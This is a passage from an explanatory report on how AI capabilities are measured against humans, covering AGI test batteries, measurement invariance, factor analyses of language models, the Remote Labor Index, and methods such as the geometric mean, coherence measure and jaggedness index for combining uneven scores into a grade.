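Nobody could carry out the full protocol with the tests that existed in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in how existing tests covered several faculties, and many of the better benchmarks were public rather than held out. A day after the date on their paper, they announced a Kaggle competition to design new tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

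The prizes totaled $200,000. The best two entries in each of the five tracks would receive $10,000 each, and the best four overall would receive $25,000 each. Submissions were open from March 17 to April 16, and results were due on June 1.

*Humanity's First Exam* came from DeepMind, whereas the competition let outsiders decide what to test. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry in the executive functions track that asks models to assign employees to shifts. A standard optimization program can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer can be scored from 0 to 100. The models averaged 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with 100 on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones.

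These results indicate how planning deteriorates as a problem grows, but they include no human scores, so no percentile can be calculated from them. Human scores would be difficult to get because the largest problems have 3,360 slots to fill, and few volunteers would complete such a schedule by hand. If testers gave everyone the optimization program, the task would mostly measure who could use it.

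The competition's openness also conflicts with the requirement for held-out questions. Kang and Aaron say Kaggle intends the results of such competitions to be open source, so that others can use them. Tests like the scheduling one partly avoid this, because a program can generate new problems whenever testers need them. For entries that rely on a fixed set of questions, testers would have to write new, private ones.

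The results came out on June 1, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, which is part of metacognition. The article also reports that online commenters called another winning entry "blatant AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work. This is weak evidence about the quality of the winners, because the article is an opinion piece that uses the episode to promote software for building applications without code, and it does not identify the disputed entry or examine its test. An entry written by AI could still contain a good benchmark, and judging it would require checking whether its tasks isolate the intended faculty.

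### Profiles of real systems

As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published a full profile of a real AI system on DeepMind's ten faculties. According to Constantin, the directors of the DeepMind Institute, including Legg, wrote in September that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but expected those gaps to close soon. These failures suggest that current systems may fall below the human median on some faculties, but identifying which ones would require scores from a human sample.

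The closest published work, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), uses a different list of capabilities. It profiles six AI systems on 18 capabilities, which cover memory, executive control, the understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills.

Prunty and colleagues reused questions from existing benchmarks. A language model followed written criteria to rate how much each question demands of each capability, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very demanding). The researchers then estimated each system's capabilities from its answers. They compare this with finding the height a high jumper can clear, which predicts the next jump better than knowing the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts. They also tested the method on simulated systems whose capabilities they already knew.

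Prunty and colleagues found larger differences between capabilities than between families of models. An organization choosing work for AI may therefore learn more from what a task requires than from which company made the model. To find out what tasks require, they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields to rate how important the capabilities were for their work.

The profiles by Prunty and colleagues do not provide the human comparison that Burnell and colleagues want. Prunty's team defined the six levels of demand using their own intuition about how many people could meet each one. They expected most adults to meet a demand at level 1 and only a small minority to meet one at level 5, but they did not test this on a human sample. They suggest that people could later answer selected questions from the same collection, which would put human and AI profiles on a common scale. Each person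 could answer only a limited number, so testers would have to divide the questions among many participants or choose a much smaller set.

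## Whether human ability tests measure the same thing in machines

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tests. This makes the scores easier to compare, but the tests may not measure the same ability in both.

In a digit-span test, a psychologist reads out random digits and the test-taker repeats them in order. Most adults manage about seven. Repeating digits has little practical use, but people who can repeat more of them also tend to do better on other mental tests, so psychologists can treat the result as evidence of wider ability. A language model can repeat hundreds of digits because it can copy them from its context window, but this doesn't show that it reasons far better than a person. The inference works for people because their abilities correlate, and an AI's abilities may not correlate in the same way.

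Any battery built from human tests may measure something different in machines. The AGI Score uses a few dozen narrow tests to represent a much wider range of abilities, and it is based on CHC theory, which comes from studies of how people differ.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if members with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a mathematics test consists of word problems in English, with expected scores given by

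score = a + b × ability

Suppose the score on a mathematics test equals a + b × ability. For native English speakers, a is 20 and b is 10, so someone with an ability of 6 scores 80. For people still learning English, b is also 10 but a is only 5, so an equally good mathematician scores 65. The 15-point gap comes from reading, not mathematics. The test can still rank people within each group, but it is biased when used to compare people from different groups.

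*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that researchers cannot interpret differences between human and model scores until they have shown that the test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. Others think this requirement is too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, notes that researchers who compare human cultures still dispute it.

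Some of the clearest failures involve personality questionnaires. These often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological instruments and compared them with two samples of 20,993 and 1,507 people. Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at -0.69 to -0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in models, meaning that models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16% in people's.

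This is good evidence that the questionnaires do not measure personality in models as they do in people. It is weaker evidence about ability tests, because these have right answers and a model cannot do well on them just by agreeing. For ability tests, researchers have mostly studied whether scores correlate across models as they do across people.

### Factor analyses of language models

Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's framework, carried out an early study of this kind with Hao and other colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning.

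The three factors fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with about as many models as tasks. They scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. The study also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling, a pattern with no obvious human counterpart.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

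Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, reading and writing, specialized knowledge, and quantitative knowledge. A model with these four abilities under a general factor produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model had a general factor and one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading. The AGI Score, by contrast, treats knowledge and reading as separate abilities worth 10 points each.

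This result suggests that researchers cannot assume the human categories will reappear when they test models, though it does not refute CHC theory as a description of people. It may also partly reflect the choice of tests, since the battery had no spatial tests and several of the "reading" tests were history questions that also required knowledge.

### General ability or more training

A general factor across models could exist only because some models had more training than others. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a part that depends on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) and an unrelated part specific to the test. If the variance of the compute part is three times that of the specific part, the correlation between the tests is 3 / (3 + 1) =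 0.75. Among models trained with the same compute, the correlation is zero.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined a related explanation, model size. It used data from 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions about subjects such as sarcasm, logic and dates. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. This factor was related to the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Kearns concluded that such a factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

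The results support a weaker conclusion. Size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor. After Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns assumed that the relationship between ability and score was curved rather than straight, even without including size. Three factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The strength of the general factor therefore depends partly on a statistical choice.

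Model size is an imperfect measure of compute, which also depends on how much text the model is trained on. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes compute in its analysis and still finds several distinct skills, including mathematics, common sense and following instructions.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute adjusted for release date instead. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he analyzed five benchmarks on which 19 models had complete results. A single component explained 90% of the variance in scores, but 77% after he removed the general improvement over time. On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 through 2025. That could mean models are becoming more specialized, as developers train some of them to reason at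 length. But the later group had only four models, and Krakauer says he cannot confirm the change statistically.

These studies suggest that size and release date explain only part of the general factor. The rest may not be general ability. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimize them for known benchmarks. A developer that optimizes a model for five popular benchmarks could raise all five scores without making the model much better at anything else.

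Models also vary in different ways than people do. Many are modified copies of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and others. Developers can change what a new model is good at by changing its training, so a correlation found among last year's models may not hold for a model trained in a new way. None of these samples includes the leading models of late 2026.

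Machines may also reach high scores through different processes than people use. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticize the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring humanlike mechanisms from human-level performance. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments to predict what people will choose. On one well-known decision task, other models without this training predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur when they were given information about the task.

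If a system does well on a test by using a shortcut, its score may not predict how it will do on other tasks, because the shortcut may not work there.

### Rating the demands of each task

An alternative is to rate the demands of each question, as Prunty and colleagues did in their workplace study. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed this method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

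Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A question about where Sally will look for her marble, after Anne moved it while Sally was away, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

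The language model GPT-4o used the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings correlated with their consensus ratings at an average of 0.86.

To estimate an ability, the researchers select questions in which no other demand is higher than the one they are studying. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the selected questions right. Adding more level-5 questions would lower that percentage but leave the estimated ability about the same, because the success rate at each level would not change. Unlike a factor score, the estimate also does not depend on which other models are in the sample.

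A grader can compare the resulting profile with the demands of a new task. If a model's logic ability is 2 and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, even if its other abilities are more than sufficient.

For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings and how easy each question was to guess. They measured the accuracy of each model's predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the language model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random predictions give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

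The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. The demand ratings therefore help predict success on unfamiliar tasks, though the predictions get worse as the tasks become less similar to those in the training data. The decline on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which were the most capable in the study.

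These results test construct validity more directly than a resemblance to human factors does, because a profile of a model's abilities should predict where the model will succeed. But the questions were all text, and most had short, easily scored answers. The method has not yet been shown to predict success at a long project with many steps.

The ratings also revealed problems with existing benchmarks. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required substantial use of several other abilities, so a low score could reflect missing knowledge or poor comprehension.

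Zhou and colleagues left out some standard human categories, including working memory and processing speed, which they consider "not very insightful for AI systems". But Hendrycks and colleagues give these two abilities 10 points each, so together they make up a fifth of the AGI Score.

### Contamination and wording

A test can also mismeasure a model's ability if the model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions but has memorized the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. It gets those 200 right and 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. If the human average is 65%, contamination alone moves the model from below average to above it.

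Held-out questions, which DeepMind's protocol requires, are the most direct protection against contamination. Another check is to use Zhou and colleagues' scale, which rates how unusual a question is. If a model does much better on common questions than on unusual ones with the same cognitive demands, its score may depend on familiarity. But the gap could also mean that the model has learned a common type of problem well, so the scale cannot prove contamination.

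Small changes in wording can also affect results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Xie and colleagues gave standard psychological questionnaires to major language models and found that scores differed by 5 to 20% between translations of the same item. Kearns notes that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift benchmark scores considerably.

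Shifts in a model's score matter more when a grader converts scores to percentiles. If human scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a change from 65 to 75 moves a model from the 31st percentile to the 69th.

### Predicting paid work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a total of $144,000. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

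The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results through July 2026. Anthropic reported the November results in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column converts each rate into an approximate number of projects.

| Results published | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
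|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives a slightly higher rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the July increase came from better software around the models, so the figures do not measure improvement in the models alone.

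No cognitive grade predicted this rise. Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's AGI Score of 57% in the month the index was released, but GPT-5.2, a later version, completed only 2.5% of the index's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues advised against treating the score as a forecast of automation, and anyone who did would have greatly overestimated what AI agents could do.

Nobody appears to have published results from the AGI Score or DeepMind's protocol for the newer models, so neither could have predicted the later increase. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety is well placed to run both the AGI Score tests and the Remote Labor Index on the same systems. The levels of Morris and colleagues are too broad to reflect the change. If Astra was still an Emerging AGI, as Legg's comments implied, it had the same grade as the original ChatGPT, even though it could complete about a fifth of the projects.

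The rise would have been hard to predict even from good measures of ability, because an agent gets no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. Suppose every project has ten steps and the agent must get them all right. If it gets each step right 69% of the time, it completes about 2.5% of projects. At 83% it completes about 16%, and at 91.5% about 41%. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in ability can produce sixteen times as many finished projects.

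The index also covers only one sample of work. Gans (2026) explains in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* why a benchmark can misstate a system's value to a particular organization. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of data analysis tasks and 30% of design tasks. It would average 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 42% at a company where 80% of the tasks are design and the rest are data analysis. Gans recommends that AI providers report results by type of task so that organizations can weight them according to their own needs.

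### Tests designed for AI

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) argues that if a test lacks measurement invariance between people and models, then either the test is flawed or the ability differs between the two groups. Either way, giving the model a human score would be misleading. The paper recommends developing tests based on how AI systems vary and fail. Such a test might examine how a model's accuracy changes as its context window fills up, which no human intelligence test was designed to measure.

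The main reply is that people want to know how AI compares with humans. Hendrycks and colleagues start from human cognition because it is the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities "a key reference point" and think a system with all of them would have a very wide range of uses. A measure without human comparison could track progress between models but could not show whether AI roughly matches human ability, which is how most people understand AGI.

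Both arguments are sound, because a human baseline does not require a human intelligence test. The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with professionals only by the quality of their work, without assuming that they share any mental ability. If a client would accept either the agent's architectural drawing or the professional's, the comparison is valid for that job, however the agent produced its drawing. A grader needs measurement invariance when treating the drawing as evidence of spatial reasoning and using it to predict performance on other tasks.

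Comparing finished work shows less about why a system fails. An agent that produces a bad drawing may have misread the client's instructions, misjudged the dimensions or failed to check the result. Burnell and colleagues therefore regard cognitive tests, which help explain failures, as complementary to tests of real work, which inform decisions about deployment. Demand scales could connect the two if researchers used them to rate the Remote Labor Index projects in advance, predicted which projects each agent would complete, and compared the predictions with the evaluators' decisions.

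## Turning an uneven profile into one grade

Even if all ten tests in a battery measured exactly what they should, the grader would still have to combine ten scores to get a single grade. For a system with uneven scores, the choice of combining rule can change that grade more than any one test result.

### Four rules applied to GPT-5

GPT-5's ten results in the AGI Score, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0 (for long-term memory storage), 40, 40, 60 and 30. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean of these percentages. The mean is 57.

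A grader could instead take the geometric mean, by multiplying the ten results and taking the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0, because one of its ten results is 0. The harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals (1/90, 1/100 and so on), and low results affect it even more. A grader could also use the minimum, so that the lowest result becomes the grade.

Now suppose GPT-5's storage result rises from 0 to 10%, which is one more point in the AGI Score.

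| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 10% | What can make up for a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 | An equal number of percentage points in any other ability |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 | An equal proportional gain elsewhere, unless a result is 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37 | Only large gains elsewhere, and nothing if a result is 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | Nothing |

Raising any one ability by ten percentage points would add 1 point to the arithmetic mean. With storage at 10%, the geometric mean would rise by 3.5 points if the gain were in storage, but by only 0.5 points if it were in general knowledge.

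Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results of their DeepMind protocol separate, but one of their profiles, above the human median in all ten faculties, works like a minimum rule. A system fits it only if its lowest percentile is above 50. Simply combining the task results within a faculty would still let a strength in one task make up for a weakness in another.

A system with full marks in every ability scores 100 under all four rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% signifies AGI. The rules can give different scores to imperfect systems. For example, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 0.

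### Problems with strict rules

The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to changes in scores near zero. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 10% adds 49 points to its overall grade, and raising it from 10% to 100% adds only about 13 more.

That first 10% is also the part graders are most likely to dispute, since a lenient one might award a point for notes a system saves between sessions. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone can tell a workaround from a genuine ability. It argues that heavy computation cannot be the test, because the ordinary training of language models requires it too. The outcome of this dispute changes the overall grade by one point under the arithmetic mean, but by half the scale under the geometric mean.

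The result also depends on how the abilities are grouped. In one version of CHC theory, storage and retrieval are a single broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them into one ability worth 20 points, the same performance would have earned GPT-5 4 of the 20, or 20%. Its total would still be 57, but its geometric mean, with the combined ability counted twice, would be 49 instead of 0.

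A deeper problem is that it may not be meaningful to average test percentages at all. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. A small difference in benchmark score can reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. This is a problem for the arithmetic mean, which treats a ten-point gain as equally valuable anywhere on the scale. It is a bigger problem for the geometric mean, which relies on ratios and so also needs a true zero. GPT-5's zero for storage means that it earned no points on those tests, and easier tests might have detected some ability.

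### Averaging over many rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over a range of them. The rules all belong to one family, the generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the results for the n abilities, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest result as p approaches −∞. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

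| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 starts at 58% because Fourati used the earlier draft of the AGI Score, which gave it an extra point for working memory. Its geometric mean is 16% instead of 0 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant. Judging by the published figures, this constant is a millionth of full marks. It is meant to represent the smallest competence a test could detect, but its size is arbitrary. If it were a thousandth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 31% and its coherence measure 29%.

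The coherence measure is also still very sensitive to a single weak ability. With the corrected results, GPT-5 scores about 23%, and raising its storage score to 10% would bring that to about 48%. A sudden jump in the measure may therefore mean only that a system no longer scores zero on one ability.

Fourati argues that strict rules suit intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory limits reasoning, for example, and in engineered systems the weakest component often limits the whole. Such dependence is plausible for some pairs of abilities, but a system without hearing may be no worse at algebra. Part of the evidence is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and this correlation does not show that either ability requires the other.

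Fourati also compares the results with scores on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and one can find a benchmark to match almost any number. For example, in Fourati's own data, the later GPT-5.1 scores 94% on one mathematics contest and 1% on another.

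The choice of tests matters at least as much as the rule for combining scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% when the coherence measure is applied to 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. None of those benchmarks tests whether a model retains what it learned in an earlier session, so the weakness that lowered GPT-5's score could not affect the result. Fourati accepts that no percentage can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities.

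Graders also have to decide how far down to apply a strict rule. Each of GPT-5's ten results is a sum of narrower ones, and seven of the ten include at least one zero. Its 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes a zero for adaptation. If graders used a true geometric mean within each ability, those seven results would all be zero, and only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would score above zero. Few people would accept that as a description of GPT-5, which earned all 4 points for speech recognition.

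### The defense of the simple mean

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally "to prioritize breadth" and provide the total for convenience, but they do not claim that strengths make up for weaknesses. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system with a 90% AGI Score and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia". They recommend publishing the full profile with the total.

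Used this way, the simple mean is easy to check by hand, and a disagreement over one point changes the total by one point. It also rises when any ability improves. Under a minimum rule, GPT-5 and GPT-4 would both score 0, although GPT-5 is better at seven of the ten abilities and worse at none.

Some empirical evidence supports letting strong skills compensate for weak ones. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits statistical models to the benchmark scores of AI systems and groups of people. The main version gives each test-taker four skills and lets a strong skill make up for a weak one on a given benchmark. A version in which a benchmark required all its skills at once did not converge, and an intermediate version made worse predictions.

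This is weak evidence for addition. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the stricter version may have failed for lack of data. The finding also concerns scores on individual benchmarks, and a system might compensate for poor memory on a one-hour test but not in a job that lasts a year.

### Weights and persistence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing a system only once. A system loses the same ten points for being slow as for retaining nothing, even though a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. And a system that scores 70% on reasoning today might score 30% on similar problems tomorrow, after a new session has removed the text it was relying on.

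The alternative is the homeostatic property cluster, a concept from the philosophy of science for a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The standard example is a biological species, whose members share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction, although no single trait defines the species and its boundaries can be fuzzy. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is similar, consisting of a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them working together under stress. Graders would then have to test both the abilities and what keeps them working together.

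Reynolds suggests weighting the abilities mainly by how strongly each one correlates with general intelligence in people, with adjustments for which abilities others seem to depend on. An illustrative set of weights is 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing together, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

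These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, because they favor the subjects it is best at. They also give memory storage less weight than the old ones did, even though Reynolds used a system with no memory storage to introduce the problem. Such a system would score 93% if it were perfect at everything else. No set of weights can fully solve this problem, because a weighted sum always lets other abilities make up for a missing one.

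The tests of persistence address the problem more directly. Reynolds proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** is based on the correlation between a system's ten results under normal conditions and its results after a delay, with rephrased questions or with tools removed. It does not register a uniform decline, so graders would report the change in average level separately.
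- **Durable learning** is the share of newly taught material that a system retains after one, three and seven days, tested in new sessions without notes or tools. If it scores 80% at first and then 80%, 60% and 40%, it has retained 100%, 75% and 50%, for an index of 0.75.
- **Error decay** measures whether a system makes fewer mistakes over several attempts with feedback. It is lower if some attempts are worse than the one before.

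Reynolds combines the three scores with a geometric mean. A system that scores 0.9 on two components, including error decay, and 0.2 on durable learning gets 0.54, compared with 0.67 under the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's zero for storage suggests that its durable learning, and therefore its combined index, would be close to 0.

Reynolds also proposes a way to identify workarounds. Testers would run the system with all its tools, with impaired tools and with none. If its score on a retrieval test fell from 80% to 70% and then 65%, the tools were extending an ability it already had, whereas a fall from 80% to 45% and then 20% would mean they were replacing one it lacked.

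All the numbers in the proposal are hypothetical, and Reynolds did not test any AI system. But the proposal can be tested. For example, Reynolds predicts that of two systems with similar totals but clearly different stability, the more stable one will do better at long tasks within six months of deployment. If it does not, the extra days of testing add little.

### The jaggedness index

A grader can also measure the unevenness itself. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a jaggedness index to do this. Morris also led the work on DeepMind's levels framework.

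They first convert the model's score on each task to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The next step is to clip the z-scores, so that anything above a limit such as 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without this step, one task at which a machine is far better than people, such as multiplying long numbers, could determine the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. It is 0 if the model has the same clipped z-score on every task, and it cannot exceed the clipping limit.

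Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
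| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. The index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles, where the older one was weak. It also has a higher average z-score, 1.38 compared with 0.49.

The average is essential because a model can have a low index without being good. A model two standard deviations below people at everything would have an index of 0, and a model could lower its index by getting worse at mathematics.

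The two human samples in the example are very different. The AIME is for students who have already scored near the top of an earlier contest, as Asia Maths Alliance's *AMC Result* explains. The puzzle figures come from *H-ARC*, for which LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people who were not selected for anything like contest success. A z-score of 0 therefore means matching a very good young mathematician on the AIME but an ordinary study participant on the puzzles.

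Suppose unselected adults averaged 1 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would score more than eight standard deviations above that average, and clipping would reduce each score to 3. The indices would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. Gemini 3 Pro would still be the smoother model, but both would look much more jagged.

The tests also limit how high a z-score can go. A model that answered every question correctly would have a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.47. The model would look somewhat jagged even though neither test had revealed a weakness. Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the method and do not endorse these benchmarks. A useful index would need many more tasks and one consistent human baseline.

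Clipping also has a drawback, because further improvement no longer affects the index once a model is three standard deviations above people at something. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, or using a measure of spread based on medians, which extreme values affect less.

### AGI as a floor with spikes above it

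Morris and colleagues use these ideas to reinterpret the levels framework. They describe AGI as a capability floor, the level a system reaches on all or nearly all tasks, with spikes of much greater ability above it. The floor determines the system's level, and the jaggedness index and full profile describe the spikes.

This reading explains why people disagree about how advanced the same system is. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to correlate with their overall view of its capabilities. The first group might cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the second the miscounted coffee mugs.

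A grade based on the floor mainly leaves out how well a system does on its best tasks. Suppose one system is at the 55th percentile of skilled adults on every task, while another is at the 55th on most tasks but programs better than anyone alive. Both have the same floor and would be graded Competent AGI, but only the second could transform the software industry. Morris and colleagues therefore say that tracking the floor alone could leave people unprepared for sudden advances in particular areas.

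Morris and colleagues hypothesize, without offering data, that the two systems would also affect employment differently. Very uneven AI would tend to complement workers, who remain better at whatever it does badly. Smoother AI might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than human labor, and then replace people quickly and on a large scale.

They are less convincing when they suggest that a system with an Emerging floor is unlikely to affect society significantly, even with substantial strengths. They reason that great mathematical ability is of little use without some minimum of memory and planning. But if Legg was right to imply that the best models of September 2026 were still Emerging, then Emerging systems can already finish some week-long programming tasks. Either the minimum of memory and planning needed is quite low, or the floor is a poor guide to when large effects begin.

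A grade based on a minimum level for nearly all tasks also doesn't show which tasks fall below that level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Little is missing if those domains are singing and judging wine, but if they include learning from experience, the gap could take years to close.

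The four-skill analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a rough estimate of the floor and the spikes at the end of August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, on tests of scientific knowledge. They were about level with a skilled generalist at long tasks that require tools. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. Four of the analysis's ten runs put them below the average person, so the height of the floor is uncertain. The spike in science may also be less impressive than it looks, since *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* attributes it largely to breadth of recall.

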